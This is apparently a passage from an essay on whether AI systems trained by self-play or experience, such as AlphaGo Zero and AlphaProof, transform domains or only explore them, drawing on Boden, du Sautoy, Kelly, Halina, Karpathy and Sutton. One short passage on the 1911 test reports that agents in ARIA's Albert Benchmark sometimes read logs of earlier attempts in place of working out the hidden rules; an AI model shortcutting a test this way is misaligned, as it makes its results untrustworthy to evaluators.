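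*The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the learning is to take place in simulated worlds. That would avoid the cost of physical experiments, but a system can discover facts about nature in a simulation only if the simulation represents those facts accurately. AlphaGo Zero is also not much of a precedent for rediscovering language, which people developed by communicating with one another over many generations.

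If Ineffable succeeded, it would show that a system can do without human data. Showing that human data does harm would also require a comparable system that started with the data and ended up worse. If Ineffable failed, that would not refute the 2025 paper's more modest argument, which allows a system to start from human knowledge. Ineffable had no product in September 2026 and does not appear to have published any results by early December.

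In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab with Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. They object to language models mainly because the models stop learning when people start to use them. Javed says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, as long as learning continues afterwards.

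The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new example damages what it has already learned. Sutton and Javed propose giving each of the network's internal numbers its own step size, which scales how far an update moves that number, and having the system learn the step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few parts of the network. Sutton and Javed would also keep adding units with random settings so that the network doesn't run out of fresh material for learning, since ordinary training supplies this randomness only at the start.

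Oak Lab is therefore a test of continual learning more than of learning without people. Sutton also distrusts simulators written by people, which conflicts with Ineffable's plan to learn in simulated worlds. In the podcast, he and Javed reported no results and described work for the next couple of years. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, so he thinks large companies with products to sell are unlikely to pursue them.

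## The view that self-play only explores what rules and reward fix

On one view, the rules of Go and the reward for winning fix a space of possible games in advance, and self-play only explores that space, even when it reaches parts that no person has seen. AlphaGo Zero got far beyond human knowledge of Go by learning from experience, but on this view it may not have changed Go at all. Silver and Sutton could still be right that a system must learn from experience to get that far.

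### Staying within the rules

In *Three Types of Creativity*, a chapter of *The Creativity Code* (2019), the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy explains Boden's distinction in terms of rules. Exploration stays "bound by the rules", while transformation changes them or drops a long-held assumption.

Du Sautoy's example of exploration in mathematics starts from four simple axioms that define a group of symmetries. Mathematicians spent 150 years listing all the basic groups that satisfy them. One of these groups, the Monster, has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms. It astonished mathematicians, although the axioms had allowed it from the start. His example of transformation is the square root of minus one, which mathematicians introduced in the sixteenth century. He counts it as transformation because many of them believed that no such number existed. Du Sautoy asks whether a computer would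 ever come up with it if all its data implied that no number has a negative square.

Self-play looks much more like the search for the Monster, though du Sautoy doesn't quite say so. In the Goethe-Institut interview *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*, he says that AlphaGo's move 37 clearly passed Boden's three tests of being new, surprising and valuable. He credits the program more than its programmers, because a Go player who had seen the idea in the code would have deleted it. But exploratory ideas can pass all three tests too, and he doesn't assign the move to one of Boden's kinds of creativity in either the chapter or the interview. By the chapter's definitions it would be exploratory, because it was a legal move in an unchanged game.

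Du Sautoy's account of AlphaGo's achievement also fits exploration. As Maclennan (2020) summarises it in a review for the British Go Journal, centuries of convention had taken human players to a local maximum, and AlphaGo found a higher one. At a local maximum, every small change of style makes a player worse, so players keep their style even if a very different one would be stronger. The rules of Go had already determined where the higher maximum was.

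The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly gives a different reason for treating games as a special case in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019). He compares AlphaGo with the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who rejected conventional tonality and arranged the 12 notes of the scale so that none of them dominates. Schoenberg's music could not count as great by the standards of its time, but it does now because it changed what people understand music to be. Kelly calls Go a "toy domain" because a strategy there is good if and only if it wins. He grants that AlphaGo has a strong claim to have created a new way of playing, but says it could not change what counts as playing well.

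Kelly's standard is demanding. In Wiggins's terms, it requires a change to the value rules, whereas Kekulé changed only the validity rules of chemistry. Self-play changes neither, so the verdict on it is the same whichever change is required.

Kelly applies the same standard to mathematics. He considers an AI that proves a famous old conjecture impressive, like AlphaGo, but nothing like Schoenberg. He thinks Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck did more, because they introduced new forms of reasoning and convinced other mathematicians that these mattered. A long list of machine proofs would not count against Kelly's view unless some of them changed how mathematicians reason.

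Kelly also argues that people can't accept a machine's output as the expression of a vision of human good. He says a program that rewrites its own rules of composition would be easy to build, but nobody could properly hear its music as a response to what the times need. This argument applies to every machine, whatever it learned from, so it doesn't help decide what self-play in particular can do. The point about fixed standards is relevant to that question, and one can accept it while rejecting everything Kelly says about machines and art.

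### Playing Go and inventing Go

In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), DeepMind's Demis Hassabis similarly contrasts finding a great new strategy in Go with inventing "a game as elegant as Go". He would want to see several inventions on that level before he considered a system a candidate for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces his thinking to a 2023 MIT panel, where he described three tiers of creativity: interpolation, extrapolation and invention.

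A program could produce thousands of new games by varying the board and the winning condition of noughts and crosses, but making a good game is hard. In *Can AI create a new game?*, Loukides (2017) set AI researchers the similar challenge of creating a game as interesting as chess or Go. Within hours he had read about Angelina, a program that already created video games.

Hassabis thinks AI works well on problems that have a huge space of combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Go has all three. Inventing an elegant game lacks a clear objective, which may be why self-play doesn't carry over to it. The space of possible games is huge, and a computer can simulate any game whose rules it has, but nobody has a formula for elegance. A designer could make one up, for example by rewarding games in which players keep improving for a long time. That formula would then fix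 what counts as a good game, just as the reward for winning fixes what counts as a good move.

### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test of the same ability in science. In the version that Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, developers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Physicists in 1911 had good reasons to look for a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across any distance, but Einstein's special relativity of 1905 ruled out any influence faster than light. Physicists also knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's predictions, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But no one yet had the idea that matter curves space and time, and that this curvature is gravity.

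The cutoff date affects how hard the test is. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis puts it at 1910. Einstein published a paper in 1911 predicting how much the Sun's gravity bends light, so a cutoff one year later could give the machine a large hint. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes another version, with a cutoff before 1905 and special relativity as the target.

A system that passed would have dropped an assumption built into the physics in its training data, without being given a list of permitted theories to choose from. AlphaGo Zero never had the chance to do this. It would count as transformation on both Boden's account and Wiggins's.

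However, producing the right equations might not be enough. Kelly notes that George Fitzgerald, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had written down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, who gets the credit because he understood what they meant. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz kept the ether, the supposed medium for light, and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it. Einstein did without the ether. Two physicists can therefore agree on the formulas when only one of them has changed the conceptual space, so an examiner would have to read the system's explanation as well as its equations.

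The wording of the question matters too. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. A system told to reconcile gravity with special relativity would have that part done for it.

The examiners would also have to keep later physics out of the training data and out of reach during the test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, had a similar problem with its Albert Benchmark, in which AI agents must discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. When old logs were visible in early runs, agents sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of working out the rules from fresh evidence.

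Hassabis said in the conversation with Manyika that systems at the time clearly could not pass. Zahavy's explanation, in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), is that language models are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly mastering formal proof, but lack a mechanism for abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain the facts. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had few observations to go on, so a system that only compresses data would have had little to compress. For a related experiment, Michael Hla trained a model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* With 3.3 billion parameters, it is far smaller than leading models, so its failure would be weak evidence about them.

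The 1911 test, which people often mention alongside AlphaGo, doesn't test learning without human data, because the system would have read Newton and Einstein's early papers. If the system passed, it would show that a machine can transform a domain after learning from people. That would count against the claim that human data keeps machines inside human ways of thinking, but it wouldn't show what a machine could do without such data.

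### A short program for perfect play

The strongest argument that self-play only explores is that the rules and scoring of a game like Go already determine perfect play, so self-play can't find anything outside them. This argument doesn't depend on Schoenberg or Einstein.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show this in full. A short program can work out the value of any position, from the first player's point of view, in three steps:

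1. If the game is over, the value is the result: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.
2. Otherwise, use this same procedure to find the value of every position that is one move away.
3. If the first player is to move, take the highest of these values. If the second player is to move, take the lowest.

Suppose the bottom row is empty and it is the first player's turn. The first player holds the top left, top middle and middle right squares, and the second player holds the other three.

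| First player's move | Second player's best reply | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Either remaining square | ½ |
| Bottom middle | Bottom left, completing a diagonal | 0 |
| Bottom right | Bottom left, completing a diagonal | 0 |

The highest value is ½, so the position is a draw and the only good move is the bottom left square. Starting from an empty board, the program does the same for all 5,478 positions that can occur. This takes a computer less than a second and shows that the game is a draw. The program is only a few lines long, but it determines perfect play in every position, so a system that learned noughts and crosses by self-play could at best match it.

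The same procedure works in principle for chess and Go, as long as the rules prevent a game from continuing forever. The rules of Go therefore determined whether move 37 preserved AlphaGo's best possible result before anyone played it. *What got lost in translation*, an essay on Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing, describes the move as just one of many that complied with the rules. The essay classes it as "generative" rather than original, although it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game.

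Information theory seems to support the argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and running a fixed procedure on data can't raise that complexity by more than the procedure's length plus a constant. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training procedure are both short, and the procedure's random choices can come from a generator seeded with a short number. A short program could therefore reproduce the trained network, which by this measure contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the training method.

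This argument risks proving too much. If the laws of nature are also simple enough to simulate, they had fixed the shape of benzene long before Kekulé thought of a ring, and his discovery would count as exploration too. Finding a result is therefore exploratory only if the discoverer's conceptual space already allowed it, even if the result was fixed in advance. Chemists' conceptual space had left out rings, whereas the rules of Go had always allowed a stone on the fifth line. The argument succeeds if those rules make up all of Go's conceptual space.

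### The reply from limited computation

Nobody could run the exhaustive program for Go. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10<sup>170</sup>. A computer that checked a billion billion positions a second would need about 10<sup>152</sup> seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

Players therefore need knowledge that the exhaustive program doesn't. Chess players, for example, count a queen as worth about nine pawns. The rules don't assign these values, and a player with unlimited computing power wouldn't need them, because it could calculate to the end of the game and work out whether each position was a win, a draw or a loss.

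Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a definition. They ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from a set of data, X. A candidate program P assigns a probability P(X) to the data, and recording the data with the program's help then takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. If the program gives the data a probability of 1/1,024, for instance, this is 10 bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the best one, P*, has the smallest total:

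total = length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second part, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits still needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough guess | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | Short |
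| Learned patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | Moderate |
| Exact calculation | 300 | 0 | 300 | Enormous |

If the time limit rules out the exact calculation, using the learned patterns is the best option and the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. With unlimited time, the exact calculation is the best option and the epiplexity falls to 300 bits, so the observer with less computing power has more to learn.

Finzi and colleagues found this effect in experiments with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells where a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict a row's state many steps later under three equally short rules. The networks quickly learned everything there was to learn from rule 15. They made no progress on rule 30, because its output was effectively random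 to them. On rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, they kept improving as they trained and absorbed much more structure.

In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With modest computing power, direct prediction worked better, and the networks learned more structure as their budgets grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so they no longer needed the patterns.

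They explain AlphaZero in the same way. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program could play perfectly, yet AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. On their account, the computation during self-play created the information in the network. This is plausible, but they argue it by analogy and did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The parameter count is a poor substitute because, as they note, the size of the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them. They also define epiplexity in terms of predicting data, and a program can predict moves well without playing well, as the comparison between AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games showed.

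Despite these gaps, the reply refutes the idea that, because the rules already contain every result, self-play adds nothing. A person who has only the rules of Go can't play well, but with AlphaGo Zero's network and a computer to run it, the same person can beat any professional. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't count how long a program takes to run.

The reply doesn't show that the conceptual space has changed. A network that learns the moving patterns of rule 54 doesn't change the rule, and AlphaZero finished training with the same legal moves and reward it started with. Those who think self-play only explores can accept all of this, because their view doesn't imply that exploration is trivial. According to du Sautoy, Boden believes exploration accounts for 97% of human creativity. To show that AlphaGo Zero transformed Go, one would have to argue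 that Go's conceptual space includes more than its rules, such as the habits and maxims players shared.

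## The view that overturning human practice is transformation

Halina argues that Go's conceptual space includes more than its rules. Boden defines a conceptual space as a group's way of thinking, and Go players have built theirs up over more than 3,000 years. AlphaGo radically changed how they think about the game. Halina therefore concludes that AlphaGo was transformationally creative with respect to Go, even though all its moves were legal. Du Sautoy's definitions suggest the opposite verdict.

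Before 2016, professional Go players generally believed that they were converging on perfect play. A Go proverb calls the second line "the route to defeat", because stones so close to the edge surround little territory. AlphaGo sometimes played there repeatedly, and players now have a joseki (a standard sequence of moves) called the giant crawl that does the same. AlphaGo also regularly left a joseki unfinished to play elsewhere and benefited, which suggests that players had misjudged some sequences they thought were balanced. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

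The word "radically" is open to doubt, because a beaten champion's remarks are better evidence of his shock than of how much the game changed. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only a modest, short-lived effect on professionals' opening moves. But he mainly measured the first two moves of each game, so he could have missed changes like the giant crawl. Halina's argument would also hold if the change were smaller, as long as it affected how players think and not just a few moves. She doesn't say how large it would have to be.

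### Transformation without general understanding

Most of Halina's paper is about whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Some ravens can get food hanging from a long string on their first trial, by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and holding it underfoot. Psychologists usually explain such insight by the animal's ability to simulate actions before trying them and to apply general knowledge of how objects behave to a new problem.

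Halina thinks AlphaGo's tree search is a fair counterpart to the simulation, but she finds no counterpart to the general knowledge. Her evidence, taken from a 2017 paper by Lake and colleagues, is that AlphaGo can't cope with small changes to the rules. People who know Go can usually adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board, or to bangneki, a Korean variant in which the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the losing margin.

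AlphaGo would do badly at bangneki because its reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 40, while in bangneki the first earns nothing and the second earns four stakes. DeepMind could retrain the program with a new reward, but the program can't adjust its own play to the new rule.

Halina concludes from AlphaGo's narrowness that transformational creativity doesn't require general understanding. The abstract of a talk making the same argument, in the University of Cambridge's *Creativity and AI*, attributes AlphaGo's success to "something akin to instrumental conditioning", in which reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Her findings that AlphaGo fails on variants of Go and that it transformed the game are compatible, because the first concerns the program's abilities and the second its effect on Go.

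### How maxims can hide good moves

Halina attributes players' long failure to find these moves to functional fixedness, the tendency to see a thing only in its usual use. In a classic experiment, people have to attach a lit candle to a wall using a book of matches and a box of tacks. Few of them think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container for tacks. Similarly, a player who has won for years by avoiding the second line, and who sees every expert avoid it too, may find it hard to see a second-line move as anything but a mistake. The proverb still helps beginners, who can't work out the value of each move.

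Halina acknowledges that there are few studies of the psychology of Go. There is better evidence from chess, where players who had a familiar solution in mind struggled to find a better one. Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which this effect lowered players' strength by about one standard deviation compared with a control group.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Noam Brown on a similar case in poker. Brown led the development of Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players had long dismissed such bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason, but many professionals now use them.

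In Go, a single expert's judgement can end a line of play. Beheim reports that Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon disappeared from professional games. Go Seigen may have been right, but once everyone stops playing a move, nobody collects the evidence that would show he was wrong.

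But people sometimes avoid a strategy even when they can see its merits. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, watched Meta's program Diplodocus succeed with a risky opening as Germany. He told Dharna and colleagues that he suspected he would score better on average if he adopted it, but he still doesn't play the full opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game.

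### Ideas that are allowed but improbable

Halina's argument conflicts with Boden's own description of transformation. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) quotes Boden as writing that transformation makes possible thoughts that were previously "literally inconceivable". Go players could already conceive of playing on the second line, since they had a proverb against it.

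Luke and Cronin avoid this problem by defining transformation in terms of probability, so for Kekulé's discovery to count, the benzene ring need only have been unlikely to occur to him, not impossible. They represent a creator's way of thinking as the probability of discovering each idea next, given the ideas already found. Exploring means searching with these probabilities as they are, and transforming means changing them. If a chemist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of thinking of a ring at each attempt, it will take 10,000 attempts on average. A new way of looking at molecules that raises the chance to 1 in 10 cuts the average to ten, without allowing anything that was forbidden before.

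This makes transformation an everyday event. One of Luke and Cronin's examples is telling a golfer to hold the club as if it were a bird, which makes a good grip more likely but doesn't make any new grip possible. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) had already treated the difference between exploration and transformation as a matter of degree, on the grounds that some searches run into hard constraints and others are limited only by biases.

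Luke and Cronin set aside changes in what people value, which they compare to accepting an idea one used to reject. This makes the Go proverbs hard for them to classify. Players who had thought of a second-line move and dismissed it changed their judgement when they came to accept it, but if the move had never occurred to them, their probabilities changed. Both probably happened, and we can't tell them apart from game records alone.

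Luke and Cronin don't discuss self-play, so we can only infer how their definition applies to a learner that never had human habits. When AlphaGo played move 37, about 325 points on the board were empty. A program playing at random would choose that point about 1 time in 325, roughly 30 times as often as Google estimated a human player would. A learner starting from random play would therefore have no human habit to overcome, and finding the move would not in itself be a transformation by their definition.

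Random play is limited in a different way, because its chance of producing any particular sequence of five opening moves is about 1 in 6 trillion. Training makes some sequences likely and others rare, so the learner acquires habits of its own. By Luke and Cronin's definition, it transforms its space whenever a change in those habits makes good new ideas reachable. AlphaGo Zero's network changed in training but stayed the same during each search, so it seems that the search explored the space and the training transformed it.

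If this inference is right, transformation happens very easily. Silver and colleagues updated the network 700,000 times in the three-day run, and many of those updates must have made some good move a little more likely. A definition that counts each of those as a transformation needs a further condition, such as a minimum size of change, to distinguish Kekulé's discovery from ordinary practice.

Luke and Cronin also concede that creativity may be mainly a way for people to get around their biases and limited memory. In that case, a machine with fewer such limits would need it less. A learner without human habits could then surprise people more than any earlier program while transforming its own way of searching less.

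### Move 37 under three readings

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver said that Go players learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line, but that AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Whether this was transformation depends on what "space" means.

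| The space is | Before the match | After the match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules allow | The move is legal | The move is legal | Exploration |
| What a searcher is likely to reach | About 1 in 10,000 for a human player | More likely for players who studied it, unchanged for AlphaGo | Transformation for those players, but not for AlphaGo |
| What a community believes | Shoulder hits belong on the third or fourth line | The fifth line can be right too | Transformation, if the belief was part of how players thought |

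Lahikainen and colleagues show how the first two verdicts can differ using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learner. It consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. If the conceptual space is the set of possible states, the learner can never transform it, because the learner can't add a state. If the space instead contains only the steps whose probability exceeds some threshold, the learner's policy helps to determine the space, so a change of policy can transform it.

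With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, for example, a move that a policy plays 1 time in 10,000 lies outside the space, while move 37, which KataGo gives a probability of 25%, lies well inside it. A learner that raised a move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 25% would have transformed its space. Lahikainen and colleagues prefer this kind of mapping in one respect, because a policy resembles the style of thinking that Boden had in mind. However, they don't say where to set the threshold, and whether a given move lies inside the space can depend on that choice.

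AlphaGo's networks did not change during the match in Seoul, so playing move 37 didn't make the program any more likely to consider such a move in its next game. Any transformation of AlphaGo's own habits must have happened earlier, during self-play. Move 37 is closer to what Wiggins calls an aberration, where a search reaches something valuable outside the space and so gives the creator a reason to change the space. Here, Go players acted on that reason. Silver says that they now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

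### Did the machine have a space to transform?

AlphaGo started with patterns of play learned from people, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play. A critic could object that AlphaGo Zero therefore had no existing way of thinking to transform. Kekulé had an assumption about molecules to give up, whereas a network with random settings has no assumptions about Go.

The best reply is that AlphaGo Zero formed habits during training and then dropped them. Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequence the program played most often. After 10 hours, it was one that began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, a sequence professionals also play, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Later, the program preferred a variation that professionals didn't know.

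*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues that one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only by choosing a starting point. If the starting point is the random network, the 3-3 invasion was a stage in AlphaGo Zero's preparation, but if it is hour 47 of training, the program already had an established way of playing corners and replaced it. Nothing in the training marks either point as the real beginning. The same difficulty arises with people, since Kekulé also spent years learning chemistry before he changed it.

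The reply works for Luke and Cronin, whose account requires only a searcher with habits. It works less well for Boden, whose definition involves a social group, because successive versions of one network are hardly a social group. Halina doesn't need the reply, because the space she has in mind belongs to the players.

### Whose thinking changed?

This exposes her to another objection, that if the space belongs to the players, then perhaps they transformed it by studying AlphaGo's games and working out what the moves were for. Marc Lanctot recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that staff in DeepMind's London office spent an hour or two after move 37 discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves. On this objection, it resembles Galileo's telescope, which helped to overturn astronomy by showing moons around Jupiter but which we don't call creative.

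The comparison with a telescope understates what AlphaGo did, though. A telescope shows what is already there, whereas AlphaGo produced a move that no one had suggested and chose it over the alternatives because it was likely to win. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. People then had to learn it, and access to the machine helped. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

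An experiment by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, separates the discovery of a strategy from its adoption. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. In human-only groups, 1 participant in 600 discovered this strategy, while a machine learner found it in under five minutes.

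Brinkmann and colleagues then put three machines into the first generation of 15 other groups. Each later generation consisted only of people, who chose someone from the previous generation to watch and copy. In nine of the groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed groups described it in their own words, so many of them had understood it. The strategy was much simpler than anything in Go, where it is easier to imagine people copying without understanding. Lee Sedol complained to MIT Technology Review that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in a forum post by towforce, 2026).

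The experiment supports crediting the machine with the discovery, which people were very unlikely to make, and crediting people with changing their own way of thinking. Halina's claim holds up if it means that AlphaGo caused a transformation by producing something new and valuable, but not if it means that AlphaGo did what Kekulé did, because Kekulé gave up a view he had held himself.

Her account also implies that if DeepMind had never shown AlphaGo's games to anyone, the same program playing the same moves would have transformed nothing. That seems wrong if creativity is an ability, but influence normally depends on other people knowing about the work. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but they did not transform biology until other scientists rediscovered them in 1900.

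## The view that discovery builds on human data

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a random game of Go ends with a winner, which gave the network a result to learn from at the start. Random attempts provide such useful feedback in few other domains. For example, a program that strings random symbols together will almost never write a valid proof of an interesting theorem. On the view that discovery builds on human data, text written by people gets a system past this stage and doesn't prevent it from going further than they did.

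### Zebras and ghosts

An influential statement of this view comes from Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a blog post by an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI. It answers an interview in which Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed whether language models are a dead end. As Karpathy summarises it, Sutton wants a system that learns by interacting with the world, with no stage of imitating web pages. Sutton thinks human bias taints a system even if pre-training only gives it a starting point, much as AlphaGo's human games left it weaker than AlphaZero. (He sounded milder in the 2026 podcast from Sequoia Capital, where he had no objection to prior knowledge as such.)

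Karpathy agrees that today's language models depend on people at every stage. People wrote the initial training text, curated the examples for later training and tuned the tasks for reinforcement learning. But he doubts that anyone has an algorithm that could learn without this human input, and he finds neither of the usual precedents convincing.

One precedent for learning without human data is AlphaZero's success at Go. Karpathy calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", because it is a closed environment with simple rules, and he can't see what the equivalent would be in the messy real world. Animals are the other precedent. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it started by twitching its muscles at random. It inherits most of this ability through genes shaped by evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can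 pre-train a model on internet data, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pre-training gives billions of parameters sensible starting values before reinforcement learning begins. He calls the resulting systems ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas distilled from human documents.

The zebra example is a good argument that learning without human data takes a lot of time and computation, but it doesn't show that such learning is impossible, because evolution had no human examples to copy. Evolution also differs from language-model training in a way that favours Sutton. Natural selection tested each inherited reflex by its consequences, whereas a language model absorbs whatever people wrote, including their mistakes. Karpathy is tentative about his view, puts his uncertainty at a double-digit percentage, and supports the people trying to prove him wrong.

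### How rarely random trial succeeds

Mathematics is a useful test of Karpathy's argument because, unlike most of the world, it has a complete set of rules and a perfect check on the result. If a system still needs human data in mathematics, the messiness of the world can't be the only reason systems need it.

Training on human proofs can make it practical for a program to find a proof that isn't among them. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 1,000 possible moves at each step and only one that works. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 2,300 times the age of the universe. Now suppose training on human proofs has taught the program to pick the right move one time in five. It then succeeds about once in 10 million attempts, which takes under three hours at only 1,000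 attempts a second.

Self-play doesn't help much in theorem proving because there is no opponent that improves along with the learner, and a theorem's difficulty stays the same across attempts.

Human text also supplies the problems worth working on. A program that derived consequences from axioms at random would prove endless trivial facts like 7 + 5 = 5 + 7. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it. A system given only the axioms would have no basis for choosing it over any other statement.

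### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, combines human data with the methods of AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user states a theorem and gives commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to prove.

For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and needs a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The first tactic sets k to m + n. This leaves the goal 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which a second tactic proves by algebra. Lean rejects any invalid step, so AlphaProof can't earn a reward for an argument that merely sounds right.

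DeepMind first trained a network on mathematical text and computer code. It then trained the network on Lean proofs written by people, so that it learned to predict which tactic a person would use next. This second step corresponds to AlphaGo's training on the games from KGS.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and people have written far more of these in ordinary language than in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate them into Lean, which produced millions of formal statements. A mistranslated problem was usually still a problem AlphaProof could practise on, and if the statement was false, AlphaProof could try to disprove it.

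Reinforcement learning then worked much as it does in AlphaZero, with tactics in place of moves. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several parts, and the search must prove all of them to complete the proof. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it and became more likely to choose those tactics again, which let it solve harder problems.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it had seen the question. A language model wrote large numbers of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and related statements. If the problem concerned all whole numbers, a variant might concern only the even ones. AlphaProof then trained on these variants by reinforcement learning. Solving one could make it more likely to try a tactic that the original problem needed. The variants gave AlphaProof tasks that were hard but not hopeless, as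 an improving opponent does for a Go program.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took days on problems that contestants had hours to solve.

| Ingredient of AlphaProof | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Mathematical text, code and the first Lean proofs | People |
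| Lean's rules and its library of definitions | People |
| Practice problems | People wrote them and a language model translated them |
| Variants of a hard problem | A language model, starting from a problem set by people |
| The proofs found in reinforcement learning | AlphaProof's own search, with Lean as the judge |

Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience because it generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with. But this ratio is a poor measure of what each kind of data contributed. If the human proofs raised the chance of success from almost zero to a level a computer could work with, the 100 million generated proofs depended on them.

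A second run without any human proofs would show how much they mattered. It might not fail completely, because random tactics can prove very easy statements, and a system could progress from there if its problems got harder in small enough steps. But AlphaProof got those steps from problems that people had written.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". The variants AlphaProof trains on are synthetic, but they are questions without answers, so AlphaProof has to find the answers by trial. This training is therefore closer to the experience Sutton recommends than to copying another model's text.

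### Three theorems from 2026

In 2026, systems trained on human data repeatedly solved problems that the people who wrote the data had tried and failed to solve. Training on human data therefore does not limit a system to what people have already achieved.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. A wave can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture limits how concentrated it can be on average over a period of time. Mathematicians had posed the conjecture in 1991 and worked out that it would imply other famous conjectures, so they knew a proof would be important long before the models found one.

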